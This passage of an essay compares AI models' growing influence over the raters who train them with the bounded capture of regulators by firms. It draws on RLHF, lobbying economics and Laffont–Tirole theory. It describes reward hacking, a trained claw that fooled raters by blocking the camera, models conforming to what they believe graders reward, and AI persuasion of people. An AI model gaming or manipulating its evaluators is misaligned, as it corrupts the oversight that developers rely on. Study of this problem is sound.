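# Does AI influence over its evaluators grow with capability while corporate capture of regulators stays bounded?

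## What does the comparison between firms and AI models claim?

Companies that build AI models have to tell good outputs from bad ones, but much of what the models do has no automatic test. For example, no program can settle whether a summary is faithful or whether advice to a worried patient is sensible. So the companies ask people, or another model standing in for people, to judge the outputs. Both kinds of judge are called evaluators or raters. The companies use their judgments to train the model and to help decide whether to release it.

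Government regulators judge companies much as raters judge AI models, and companies have good reason to try to influence their regulators. Some people who argue about the dangers of AI find the history of regulation reassuring, because large companies pursue goals that differ from the public's and sometimes succeed in influencing their regulators, yet the world has coped. The objection is that a company's influence over its regulator is limited by its money, staff and political access, while a model's influence over its raters grows as models improve.

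### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that put raters at the centre of AI training, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from a model that has already learned to generate text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After many such choices, the developers train a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and returns a score predicting how well people would rate it. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 for A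 gives about 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers update the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

The updated model then produces new outputs for raters to judge, and the cycle repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in commercial use, developers keep revising both the preference data and the reward models. It also notes that an AI judge can replace the human one, which scales better but may carry the AI judge's biases into training. RLHF is no longer the only method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial general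 training and shape its behavior. Another part rewards answers in domains where correctness can be checked. That part has no rater to influence, so the concern about raters applies to the rest of post-training.

What the reward model learns is approval. As Casper and colleagues point out, approval and actual quality come apart whenever an output can mislead the person judging it. It helps to split a rating in two:

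rating = the verdict the evaluator would reach with full information + the shift the output produces

The size of that shift is *evaluator influence*. In an invented example, answer A deserves a 7 and gets a 7, while answer B deserves a 6 but gets a 9 because its confident tone adds 3 points. Training on these ratings moves the model towards B, because the update depends only on the total rating. Raters are supposed to correct the model, but developers have also optimized it to win their approval, so training can teach it to exploit any mistake they make consistently.

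### What counts as capture

Regulators have a similar problem, and the literature on it is much older. In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". James Kwak quotes this line in ProMarket and lists the classic means of capture: bribes, political donations and the revolving door, through which officials move between the agency and the firms it oversees. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more carefully, as regulation repeatedly turning away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

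People often cite the Minerals Management Service as an example of regulatory capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics accused this US agency of acting as a rubber stamp for the oil company BP. The Obama administration abolished it and split its duties among three new agencies. The blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls it a textbook case. Carpenter and Moss are more cautious about such cases. They argue that capture is plausible when officials socialize with industry managers, but that neither this nor the fact that an industry benefits from a rule proves it. Proof requires showing what the public interest was, that policy shifted away from it, and that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

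They also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rules or replacing the agency. Most of the agencies examined in their volume appeared to be weakly captured. Findings like this lead people to think a company's influence over its regulator has a limit.

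### Where the comparison comes from

Several writers on AI have compared AI models to firms. They use *reward hacking* to mean scoring well by exploiting a gap in the scoring system without doing what the designers intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking to a company's lawyers finding legal ways around a tax, and compares an AI tampering with its own reward to a company trying to change the law. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares patching one reward hack after another to the whack-a-mole that financial regulators play against firms looking for loopholes.

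In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that companies and AI systems both pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profit or a good rating, and that these measures gradually diverge from what people care about. For companies, he writes, the end point includes manipulating consumers and "capturing regulators". People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually this becomes too hard for human reasoning, and the corrections also come to depend on trial and error. Christiano concedes that in the short run all this would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying, which partly explains the comparison's appeal. In his account, though, corporate capture also keeps getting worse.

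Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used the comparison to object to the usual case for AI catastrophe. That case holds that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that systems that capable would take control of the future. Grace restated the argument with the word "corporation" in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things no individual can. She admits that a couple of pieces don't carry over, but most of the argument does, and it leads to the conclusion that corporations will wreck the future. Almost everybody rejects that conclusion, so the original argument "proves too much".

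Grace anticipated the obvious objection that corporations may be safe because they consist of people who can rein them in, because they are not smart enough, or because they are not coherent enough. But then anyone making the argument about AI has to identify the feature that makes the difference and show that AI lacks it.

Critics of her essay answered that corporations have no clear route to becoming more powerful than humanity as a whole. Each corporation contains only a small share of the world's people, and those people only partly agree on what they want and are hard to coordinate. The critics argued that AI capabilities can grow much further than those of any group of humans. They granted that economic competition might also lead to a very bad outcome in the long run, but far more slowly.

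Adding people to a firm helps less and less. Suppose, for example, that each employee proposes one plan, that the quality of plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the firm always picks the best. The best plan averages about 131 with 10 employees, about 150 with 100, and about 165 with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. This overstates how well a real firm would do, because employees tend to think alike and a manager may not recognize the best plan.

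Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, makes the same case in more detail. A company can beat any individual at work that divides well among many people, such as designing an airliner, but it does much worse at work that doesn't. In 2010, a firm the size of Microsoft could not have played the board game Go much better than its strongest player. Firms also think no faster than their staff, and their rivals, governments and the public think just as fast. Executives can be punished personally, however much the company stands to gain. An advanced AI might escape all of these checks, and Arbital lists superhuman psychological manipulation as one way it could. Arbital objects to inferring that such a system is safe because corporations came first, which it calls "precedented therefore harmless" reasoning.

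These replies answer the charge that the AI argument applies equally to corporations, but they establish little about raters. They concern power in general, and Arbital mentions manipulation as something a superintelligence might achieve, without evidence about how far it could go. A model could become vastly better at chemistry but only slightly better at getting a wrong answer past a careful reader.

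### Is there room above human level?

Grace also raised that possibility, under the heading of "headroom". An AI can vastly outperform people at a task only if the task leaves room to do so. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe much better than a competent adult, and forks can hardly be improved. In weather forecasting, chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, so a cleverer forecaster soon reaches the same limit.

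Influencing people might be a task with little headroom, meaning little room to do better than humans already do. In a hypothetical world Grace describes, human behaviour turns out not to be "manipulable very far beyond what we have explored", and people soon get better at resisting better advertising. But she guesses that tasks in general have a lot of headroom, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

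Grace's account includes two different constraints on influence. One is that, past some point, no choice of words moves an audience any further. The other is that an opponent may keep improving. Grace puts contests against an improving opponent among the tasks where headroom is probably large, since there is always something to gain by being a little better than the other side. So if raters resist a model's influence only because they keep getting better at their work, they have to keep improving, and the model has not reached a ceiling.

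Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems are reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, at least in text conversations. Any ceiling on AI persuasion is therefore above the human level. How far above matters a good deal, though *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about an AI trying to persuade the head of an AI company, argues that even a small margin may be enough to do harm.

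### Two premises

The claim that the comparison breaks down rests on two separate statements.

1. **The growth premise:** evaluator influence rises with capability.
2. **The ceiling premise:** there is a most that a company can obtain from its regulator with the money, staff and access it has. Call this its *capture capacity*. It stays bounded.

AI influence over evaluators could grow with capability whether or not corporate capture of regulators stays bounded, so each claim needs its own evidence. Data on lobbying budgets, for example, can't show whether a better model misleads its raters more.

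"Rises" is also vague, because it doesn't specify the shape of the curve relating influence to capability. The easiest input to measure is model scale, or size, which researchers usually express as the amount of computation used to train the model. Scale is only part of capability, since post-training can change what a model does without making it bigger, but it can serve as the curve's horizontal axis.

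One possibility is that influence keeps growing with scale, without limit. A percentage cannot literally do this, since raters cannot accept more than 100% of a model's wrong answers. In practice, it would mean that influence keeps rising until a good rating carries no information about quality.

Under log-linear growth, influence rises by a fixed amount each time scale is multiplied by ten: influence = a + b × log₁₀(scale). This curve has no built-in ceiling either, but it rises slowly relative to scale. If each tenfold increase added 2 points (again an invented figure), going from 10 points to 20 would take a model 100,000 times larger. Influence would still rise at a constant rate over time if developers kept multiplying scale by ten at regular intervals.

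Under saturation, a model's influence over its evaluators levels off at a fixed ceiling as the model scales. This pattern, which is the audience limit in Grace's sketch, would make a model most like a company.

Influence could also stay near zero across several generations of models before it begins to climb. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that training gives a system an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward. Trying to influence people doesn't increase the reward of a model too weak to change anyone's mind, but it often does for a model that can change minds easily. A lack of growth across early models would therefore be poor evidence that influence has a ceiling.

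### Influence with and without an aim

Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. They say a system has intent when its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the system has an inner life. The distinction gives two kinds of influence over raters.

*Selected influence* does not require a plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an early experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The raters watched through a single camera. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp, and the raters rewarded it. The system had no representation of the raters and no plan to deceive them, but training reinforced the movements that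 happened to earn their approval.

*Aimed influence* requires the model to have some representation of its evaluator and to act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader that scores the model's work preferred a certain coding style and the user or developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the grader's preferences had no more effect than the user's or developer's, the two copies should have written similar code. Instead, the gap between them tended to widen in the grader's favour from early versions to late ones,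 while comparisons that left out the grader stayed near zero. One late version, when asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after coming across a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it represents its grader as rewarding. The behaviour falls short of evaluator influence, because the models conformed to the grader's supposed preferences and did not shift its verdict away from the one it would have reached with full information. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about graders.

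The distinction matters for the comparison because Carpenter and Moss include intent in their definition of capture. Under their definition, corporate history is a record of aimed influence, so it tells us little about the claw, where nobody set out to influence the evaluator. Selected influence may be easier to deal with in one respect. A second camera would have exposed the claw's trick, but a model that aims to influence its evaluator could adjust to the second camera.

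### What corporate history could tell us

Suppose corporate capture of regulators does have a ceiling. If models' influence over their evaluators grows without limit, then at some level of capability it will exceed the influence any company has had over its regulators, and the corporate record covers only the period before that. Log-linear growth would also pass the corporate ceiling, but more slowly, so the record would be a fair guide for some time, depending on how fast developers scale up. If models' influence levels off instead, the history of regulation is reassuring if their ceiling is no higher than the corporate one, but much less so if it is far higher. The two can be compared only roughly, because there is no common unit for a regulator's biased decision and a rater's inflated score.

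If the ceiling premise is false and companies' capacity for capture keeps growing as they do, the supposed difference between firms and models largely disappears, at least if models' influence over their evaluators grows too. I don't think this would support people who find corporate history comforting. The record would cover only the companies that have existed so far, and coping with them would be weak evidence that we could cope with larger companies with more capacity for capture. If models' influence levelled off and companies' did not, companies would be the bigger worry. History would still reassure if the public was saved by the ability to repair the damage afterwards, as when a government abolishes a failed agency, and if that ability held up however strong the influence became.

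## What limits a company's hold over its regulator?

The ceiling premise is that the influence a company can gain through its money, staff and access stays bounded. Much of the argument for it comes from economists who thought capture was common.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), described regulation as something an industry gets from a political party in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. He argued that industries rarely ask for cash subsidies, which attract newcomers who then share the money, and prefer rules that keep competitors out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

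If industries buy regulation, Stigler thought, the price probably rises with the size of the industry. Larger industries ask for programs that cost everyone else more, so they provoke more opposition, and they also have more of their own members to persuade. But he expected the price to rise more slowly than the industry's size, so big industries still do better than the smallest ones, which usually can't buy regulation at all.

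An industry also gets less favorable regulation than it would have written for itself. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Official procedures are slow and expensive too. Reviews by the Federal Power Commission made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state.

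Opposition from other groups also limits a company's hold over its regulator. In the early 1930s railroads wanted states to set low weight limits for trucks, which were taking their short-haul freight, while farmers wanted heavy trucks. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier ones, so the railroads got their way mostly where few farmers stood to lose. Limits were also higher where railroads carried goods over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

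### What a regulator's silence is worth

Stigler gave reasons to expect a limit but didn't work out where it lies. Laffont and Tirole derived one in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991).

In one model of regulation, an agency oversees a monopoly, and Congress pays the firm's costs plus a fee. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress doesn't. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, put in less effort, and still collect the fee meant for a firm that had to work harder. Economists call this profit from private knowledge an information rent.

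The agency investigates the firm and sometimes obtains proof of whether its technology is efficient. It can show Congress the proof or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge proof. If it shows that the firm is efficient, the firm loses its rent. That loss is the firm's *stake*, and the firm will never pay more than its stake for the agency's silence. An inefficient firm earns no rent, so it has no reason to pay.

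The agency also receives less than the firm spends. Bribes carry a risk of prosecution, officials would rather have cash than expensive dinners, and some of them dislike neglecting their duty to the public. Laffont and Tirole express all this as a single number, λ: each 1 of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ. This gives the ceiling:

most the agency can receive = stake / (1 + λ)

Suppose the agency's silence is worth $100 to the firm, and each dollar the firm passes to the agency costs it $1.50. If the firm spends the full $100, the agency receives about $67. Congress can defeat the bribe by paying the agency slightly more, say $68, for proof that the firm is efficient. The public gains, because the proof saves it the $100 that the firm would otherwise have kept. Raising taxes has its own cost, about 30 cents per dollar in the US by the estimates Laffont and Tirole use, but that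 cost applies to both the $100 and the $68.

Congress can also shrink the stake by giving a firm that reports high costs a contract that reimburses most of them and rewards effort only weakly. An efficient firm then gains less by posing as inefficient. If the stake falls to 60, the ceiling falls to 40. But such contracts give the industry less reason to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole think most of the damage from capture comes from the rules governments adopt to prevent it, and only a little from the favours themselves. A firm can end up worse off for having influence, because Congress cuts its rent in response.

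The ceiling rises with the stake. If the stake rises from 100 to 1,000 and λ stays the same, the most the agency can receive rises from 67 to 667. A cheaper way of passing on benefits also raises the ceiling, though never above the stake itself. So the theory supports a modest version of the ceiling premise, in which a company's influence is limited at any given time but the limit can change.

Rival pressure groups don't reliably weaken a company's hold over its regulator either, even if they did in the trucking case. Laffont and Tirole add to their model a group of environmentalists who are harmed by the firm's pollution. Congress orders less output when it is poorly informed, so the environmentalists, like the firm, sometimes want the agency to withhold information. To weaken that motive, Congress raises the output it orders when poorly informed, which increases the efficient firm's rent.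 Better-organized environmentalists therefore make the firm richer, at least when the public can't do without its product.

Much of the argument depends on the assumptions that Congress wants what is good for the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification, and that it can recognize proof.

### Money

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies don't buy more influence if they can get it at a good price. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated his numbers. Candidates, parties and political organizations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 US elections, and the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. If one published estimate of the effect of donations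 on votes is right, $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 bought more than $5 billion of benefits over five years.

Ordinary investments return far less than that, and companies didn't act as if they expected such returns from political donations. American companies and unions give to candidates through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations from managers or members. A PAC could give each candidate up to $10,000 in a two-year election cycle, but the average gift was $1,700, and only 4% of gifts came near the limit. Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

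Ansolabehere and colleagues argue against reading these figures as a sign that influence is so cheap that nobody needs to spend more on it. They say such high returns would have attracted many new donors, who never appeared. They think most political giving is closer to giving to charity. Total campaign spending tended to follow people's incomes and how close the races were, rather than government spending, which it should have followed if donors were investing in favours.

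Their evidence on votes points the same way. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress, and in about three out of four, the money had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also analyzed the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, scoring each member from 0 to 100 on how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. With basic controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, compared with more than 30 points for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of the money disappeared.

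This is good evidence about campaign gifts and recorded votes under the rules of 2000. It is weaker evidence about regulators, who don't run for office. Ansolabehere and colleagues do, however, cite a study of import-duty decisions by the US International Trade Administration, which found that an industry's PAC contributions typically did not affect its chances of a favourable ruling. Organized groups also spend less on campaign gifts than on other forms of influence.

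### Staff

More political money in the US goes to lobbying than to campaign contributions. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) put lobbying at about $2 billion a year and campaign contributions at about $500 million every two years. Much of the lobbying money pays for lobbyists, so one might expect the side with more of them to win.

Earlier research often looked at famous lobbying fights, which are unlikely to be typical. Baumgartner and colleagues took a random sample of the reports that lobbying organizations must file, weighted towards the most active organizations. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue that had crossed their desk. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to what clinical social workers could charge for nursing home visits. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, sorted the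 participants into 214 sides, and followed the issues for four years.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* reports that 60% of the campaigns it studied failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Besides donations, Baumgartner and colleagues measured resources such as lobbying budgets, membership, assets and the number of former officials on the payroll.

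One limit is that rich groups seldom fight alone against poor ones. In *“Lobbying and Policy Change” 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues look back at the project and explain that most sides included both. Another limit is that there may be few people left to persuade. About 40% of the advocates that Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, and neutral decision-makers were rare. Lobbyists spent most of their effort helping officials who already agreed with them. Before one campaign began, the lobbyists' own count put 354 of the 435 House members firmly on one side or the other, which left 81 for any additional lobbyists to work on.

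However, defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. An industry that wants a new favour will therefore usually fail, but one that won its favours decades ago keeps them as long as policy doesn't change. The sample also leaned towards issues that involved Congress. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that it probably undercounts small regulatory matters, which companies often leave to lawyers and engineers who don't register as lobbyists. One would expect capture to be easiest in those matters.

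Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts these findings with a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. For more than 2,000 policy questions, they recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most. Those positions predicted government action substantially better than public opinion did. Both findings could be true if organized interests usually beat an unorganized public but gain little from extra staff and money when they fight each other. Their influence would then have a high limit.

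### Access

In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, businesses had more than twice as much support from high-level allies, such as party leaders and White House officials, as citizens' groups did. The average business also had about one recent government official lobbying for it, six times as many as the average union.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured how much a lobbyist's connection to a serving senator is worth. They followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and compared the revenue these lobbyists brought in before and after the senator left office. The lobbyists still had their skill and knowledge of Congress, but their revenue fell abruptly by an average of 24% and stayed down. Revenue also fell in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, which makes it hard to argue that the lobbyists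 were already in decline.

So clients pay for whom a lobbyist knows, and they can lose that connection when a politician loses an election or dies. This limits how much access a company can accumulate, because it has to keep buying new connections. It limits the company less than the lobbyist, though, because the company can hire someone who used to work for another senator. Lobbying revenue also measures only what clients thought a connection was worth, and they may have overpaid.

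With regulators, access often comes with the prospect of a job in the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm might prefer offering jobs to paying bribes. A bribe has to stay secret, so it can't convince the next regulator that the firm keeps its promises. A well-paid job for a lenient ex-official is public, so everyone still at the agency can see that leniency is rewarded. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this would be a cheaper way to pass on benefits, which would raise the limit on the firm's hold over its regulator. De Chiara and Schwarz find that, instead of banning such moves outright, it usually works better to allow or forbid the job depending on what the official reported about the firm, which again rewards honesty.

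It is less clear how often regulators go easy on firms in the hope of a job. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, describe the empirical support for this motive as weak. In the research they cite, junior and mid-level staff commonly sympathized with the regulated firms, but only a small fraction looked for work in the industry or found it.

### Changing who pays the auditor

A government can sometimes take influence away from companies after they have gained it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids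 in smoke, when 59% actually did.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a different auditing system. Auditors in this system were matched with plants at random and received a fixed fee from a common fund, so they no longer depended on the plants for work. Other teams repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't, and the plants then cut their pollution.

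In this case, influence that had corrupted most of an audit system largely disappeared within two years, with no change in how rich or well connected the plants were. The new system changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which of them reduced the influence. Paying for accuracy is close to Laffont and Tirole's reward for honest reporting, while random assignment stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. The reform also needed a regulator willing to try it and something a second team could measure. Anyone with the right equipment can retest the smoke from a chimney, but many of the judgments regulators make are harder to check.

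### Influence without payment

The strongest objection to the ceiling premise starts from those judgments. Companies also influence regulators through information, expertise and a shared outlook, none of which requires payment.

Agrell and Gautier show how this can happen even when nobody breaks a promise or a law. As in Laffont and Tirole's account, a government relies on a regulator to learn whether a firm's costs are high or low. As an invented example, suppose the regulator can spend 10 on an investigation that is right 90% of the time. The firm offers its own study for free, but that study is right only 60% of the time. The government sees that it has received a report, but it can't tell how accurate the report is or who did the work. It pays the regulator 10 for the report. The regulator passes on the firm's study and keeps the 10, and the firm keeps more of its rent because the government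 knows less.

Agrell and Gautier call this *soft capture*. The firm passes nothing to the regulator except a study, so λ doesn't matter and the government has no bid to beat. A bonus for producing reports wouldn't help, since the regulator would collect it for the firm's study too. The government would have to give the regulator a reason to care about the quality of the decision, and Agrell and Gautier think it may find this more expensive than tolerating the capture. The firm is in much the same position as an AI model whose confident tone persuades a rater, since neither has to give anything up to gain influence.

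The main example is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers under its rules rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff shrank from 2,300 to 2,100. OSHA relied heavily on safety standards written by trade and professional associations, and it used the industry's estimates of what its rules would cost. For a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, industry consultants predicted compliance costs of $1 billion, but the actual costs were less than $280 million.

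Agrell and Gautier describe a similar case in Sweden, where in 2001 the electricity regulator endorsed a scheme, designed by the industry's own association, for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's scheme. Neither case would satisfy Carpenter and Moss as proof of capture, since nobody knows what rules a better-informed agency would have written. But a cap on lobbying budgets probably wouldn't have changed either outcome.

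AI policy is a likely place for this kind of influence, because the companies know far more about their systems than officials do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, most of them in the US, without approaching anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most at the time. These were some of the answers:

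| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research that officials then rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what to disclose about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people they look up to | 7 |
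| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

The experts said companies warn officials that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, and disclose less about their newer systems than they did about earlier ones. One expert, who had worked in Congress, said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to challenging the military on its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more.

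Status is a less visible source of influence. Some executives dismissed outside critics as out of date and presented the engineers who build AI as the only people who really understand it. Another expert said some politicians simply wanted to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". Wei and colleagues count this as *cultural capture*, in which officials lean towards the views of people they admire, know socially or identify with. These officials may sincerely believe that they have weighed the arguments and found the company's better.

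The counts show how many interviews each channel came up in, not how far it moved policy. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues also stress that officials need some of the information companies give them. A regulator that refused all of it would make worse rules.

I think this objection changes the limit more than it removes it. A firm still can't gain more than its stake. But when it works through information, its influence over the regulator's decisions depends less on its budget than on how much the regulator can find out for itself or learn from people who don't depend on the firm. In AI, outside researchers are less independent than they look, because many academics rely on companies for funding or for the computing power to study large models. Wei and colleagues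 recommend independent funding for such research and more technical experts inside government. Both cost money, so the limit on a firm's influence here depends on the public's budget.

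## Do those limits hold as firms grow and use AI?

As a company grows, it usually has more to gain from its regulator, so the limit on its influence may be higher in ten years than it is today. Most of the evidence is about lobbying spending, because American companies have to report it, and there is no similar record of influence.

### Lobbying and the size of the firm

Lincoln (2020), in *Power Law Lobbying*, followed 1,711 American public companies from 1998 to 2015. Those that lobbied the federal government at some point averaged $8.7 billion in annual sales, compared with about $1 billion for those that never did. Among companies that lobbied, having 1,000 more employees was associated with spending about $7,700 more a year on lobbying, or less than $8 per employee.

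Small firms often don't lobby at all. The economist Matilde Bombardini argued in 2008 that organizing politically has start-up costs, which a large firm can spread over more assets. Her model predicts that industries with more firms above a certain size will lobby more. The data fit this prediction, and the pattern helps explain why tariffs protect some industries more than others.

Lobbying spending grows more slowly than a firm's revenue, though. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, compiled almost a million federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. They found that a 1% rise in revenue went with a rise of less than 1% in lobbying spending. This elasticity was not significantly different between the top firms in a sector and the rest. If it were 0.5, for example, a firm whose revenue grew to 100 times its original level would spend 10 times as much on lobbying.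 In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 firms with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that spent most on lobbying.

An elasticity below one doesn't cap spending, which keeps rising as the firm grows, much as Stigler guessed about the price of regulation. A sector can also spend little and still have a lot of influence. Agriculture spent less on lobbying than any other sector, and only about 55 organizations a year lobbied for it, compared with an average of 427 across all sectors. McCarty and Shahshahani suspect that these few organizations face so little opposition that they don't need to spend much.

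### What happens after a merger

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) argues that market power gives firms both more ability to gain political power and more need for it. As ProMarket explains, a small firm in a competitive market has no unusual profits to spend on politics, and the cost of changing the rules would usually exceed its share of the benefit. A dominant firm has such profits and gets more of the benefit. It can then use its political power to make more money, which pays for more political power. Zingales calls this a "Medici vicious circle", after the family that controlled Renaissance Florence.

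Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested part of this by looking at what firms spend after they merge. In their model, two rivals sell the same product, and a regulator can raise demand for it, for instance by taxing imports. Suppose the keenest customer would pay 10 more than the product costs to make, and a tax on imports raises this to 12. The tax is worth 4.9 to each rival, or 9.8 to both. If they merge, it is worth 11 to the new firm, because competition between them no longer passes some of the benefit on to customers. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the merger raises the firm's stake, and so the most it would pay.

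American data from 1999 to 2017 fit the model. After the average merger, the firms involved spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying per half-year, or roughly 15% to 35% more. The effect was larger for big firms and for mergers within one industry. Mergers also made firms 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, a sizeable change given that only 8% of firms lobbied at all when the data began. Firms with such a team went on to lobby in 87% of the remaining half-years.

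Some other factor might have led firms both to merge and to lobby more, so Cowgill and colleagues also used a second method. Mergers come in waves and are more common in some industries than others. The researchers used these patterns to predict when each firm would merge, and found an even larger effect. They saw little sign that firms had raised their spending before the merger to get it approved.

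This result is hard to reconcile with an elasticity below one. At an elasticity of 0.5, a firm twice the size spends only 1.41 times as much, so two equal firms that merged should cut their combined lobbying by about 29%, but Cowgill and colleagues found an increase. This is probably because they compared firms at the same combined revenue, which isolates the effect of having one fewer competitor. If so, a firm that grows by buying its rivals gains more reason to lobby than one that grows by winning customers.

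Neither study measured what the extra lobbying achieved. Resources explained little about which side won in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample of lobbying fights, so a third more lobbying may increase influence by much less than a third.

### Checks on larger firms

The Medici circle can also be interrupted. According to the CFA Institute's (2018) summary of Zingales's argument, the circle's strength depends on six conditions outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and campaign finance law.

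Rival firms are another check. McCarty and Shahshahani found that lobbying was less concentrated than the markets, and smaller technology companies do campaign against large ones like Google. But firms in the same industry often want the same favours. Cowgill and colleagues found that trade associations also lobbied more after mergers among the firms in their industry.

Antitrust law could stop the circle earlier by blocking the merger, but American authorities asked for further information on less than 4% of the deals reported to them in each year from 2010 to 2019. VoxEU's *Political power and market power* suggests that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account.

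### The AI industry's money

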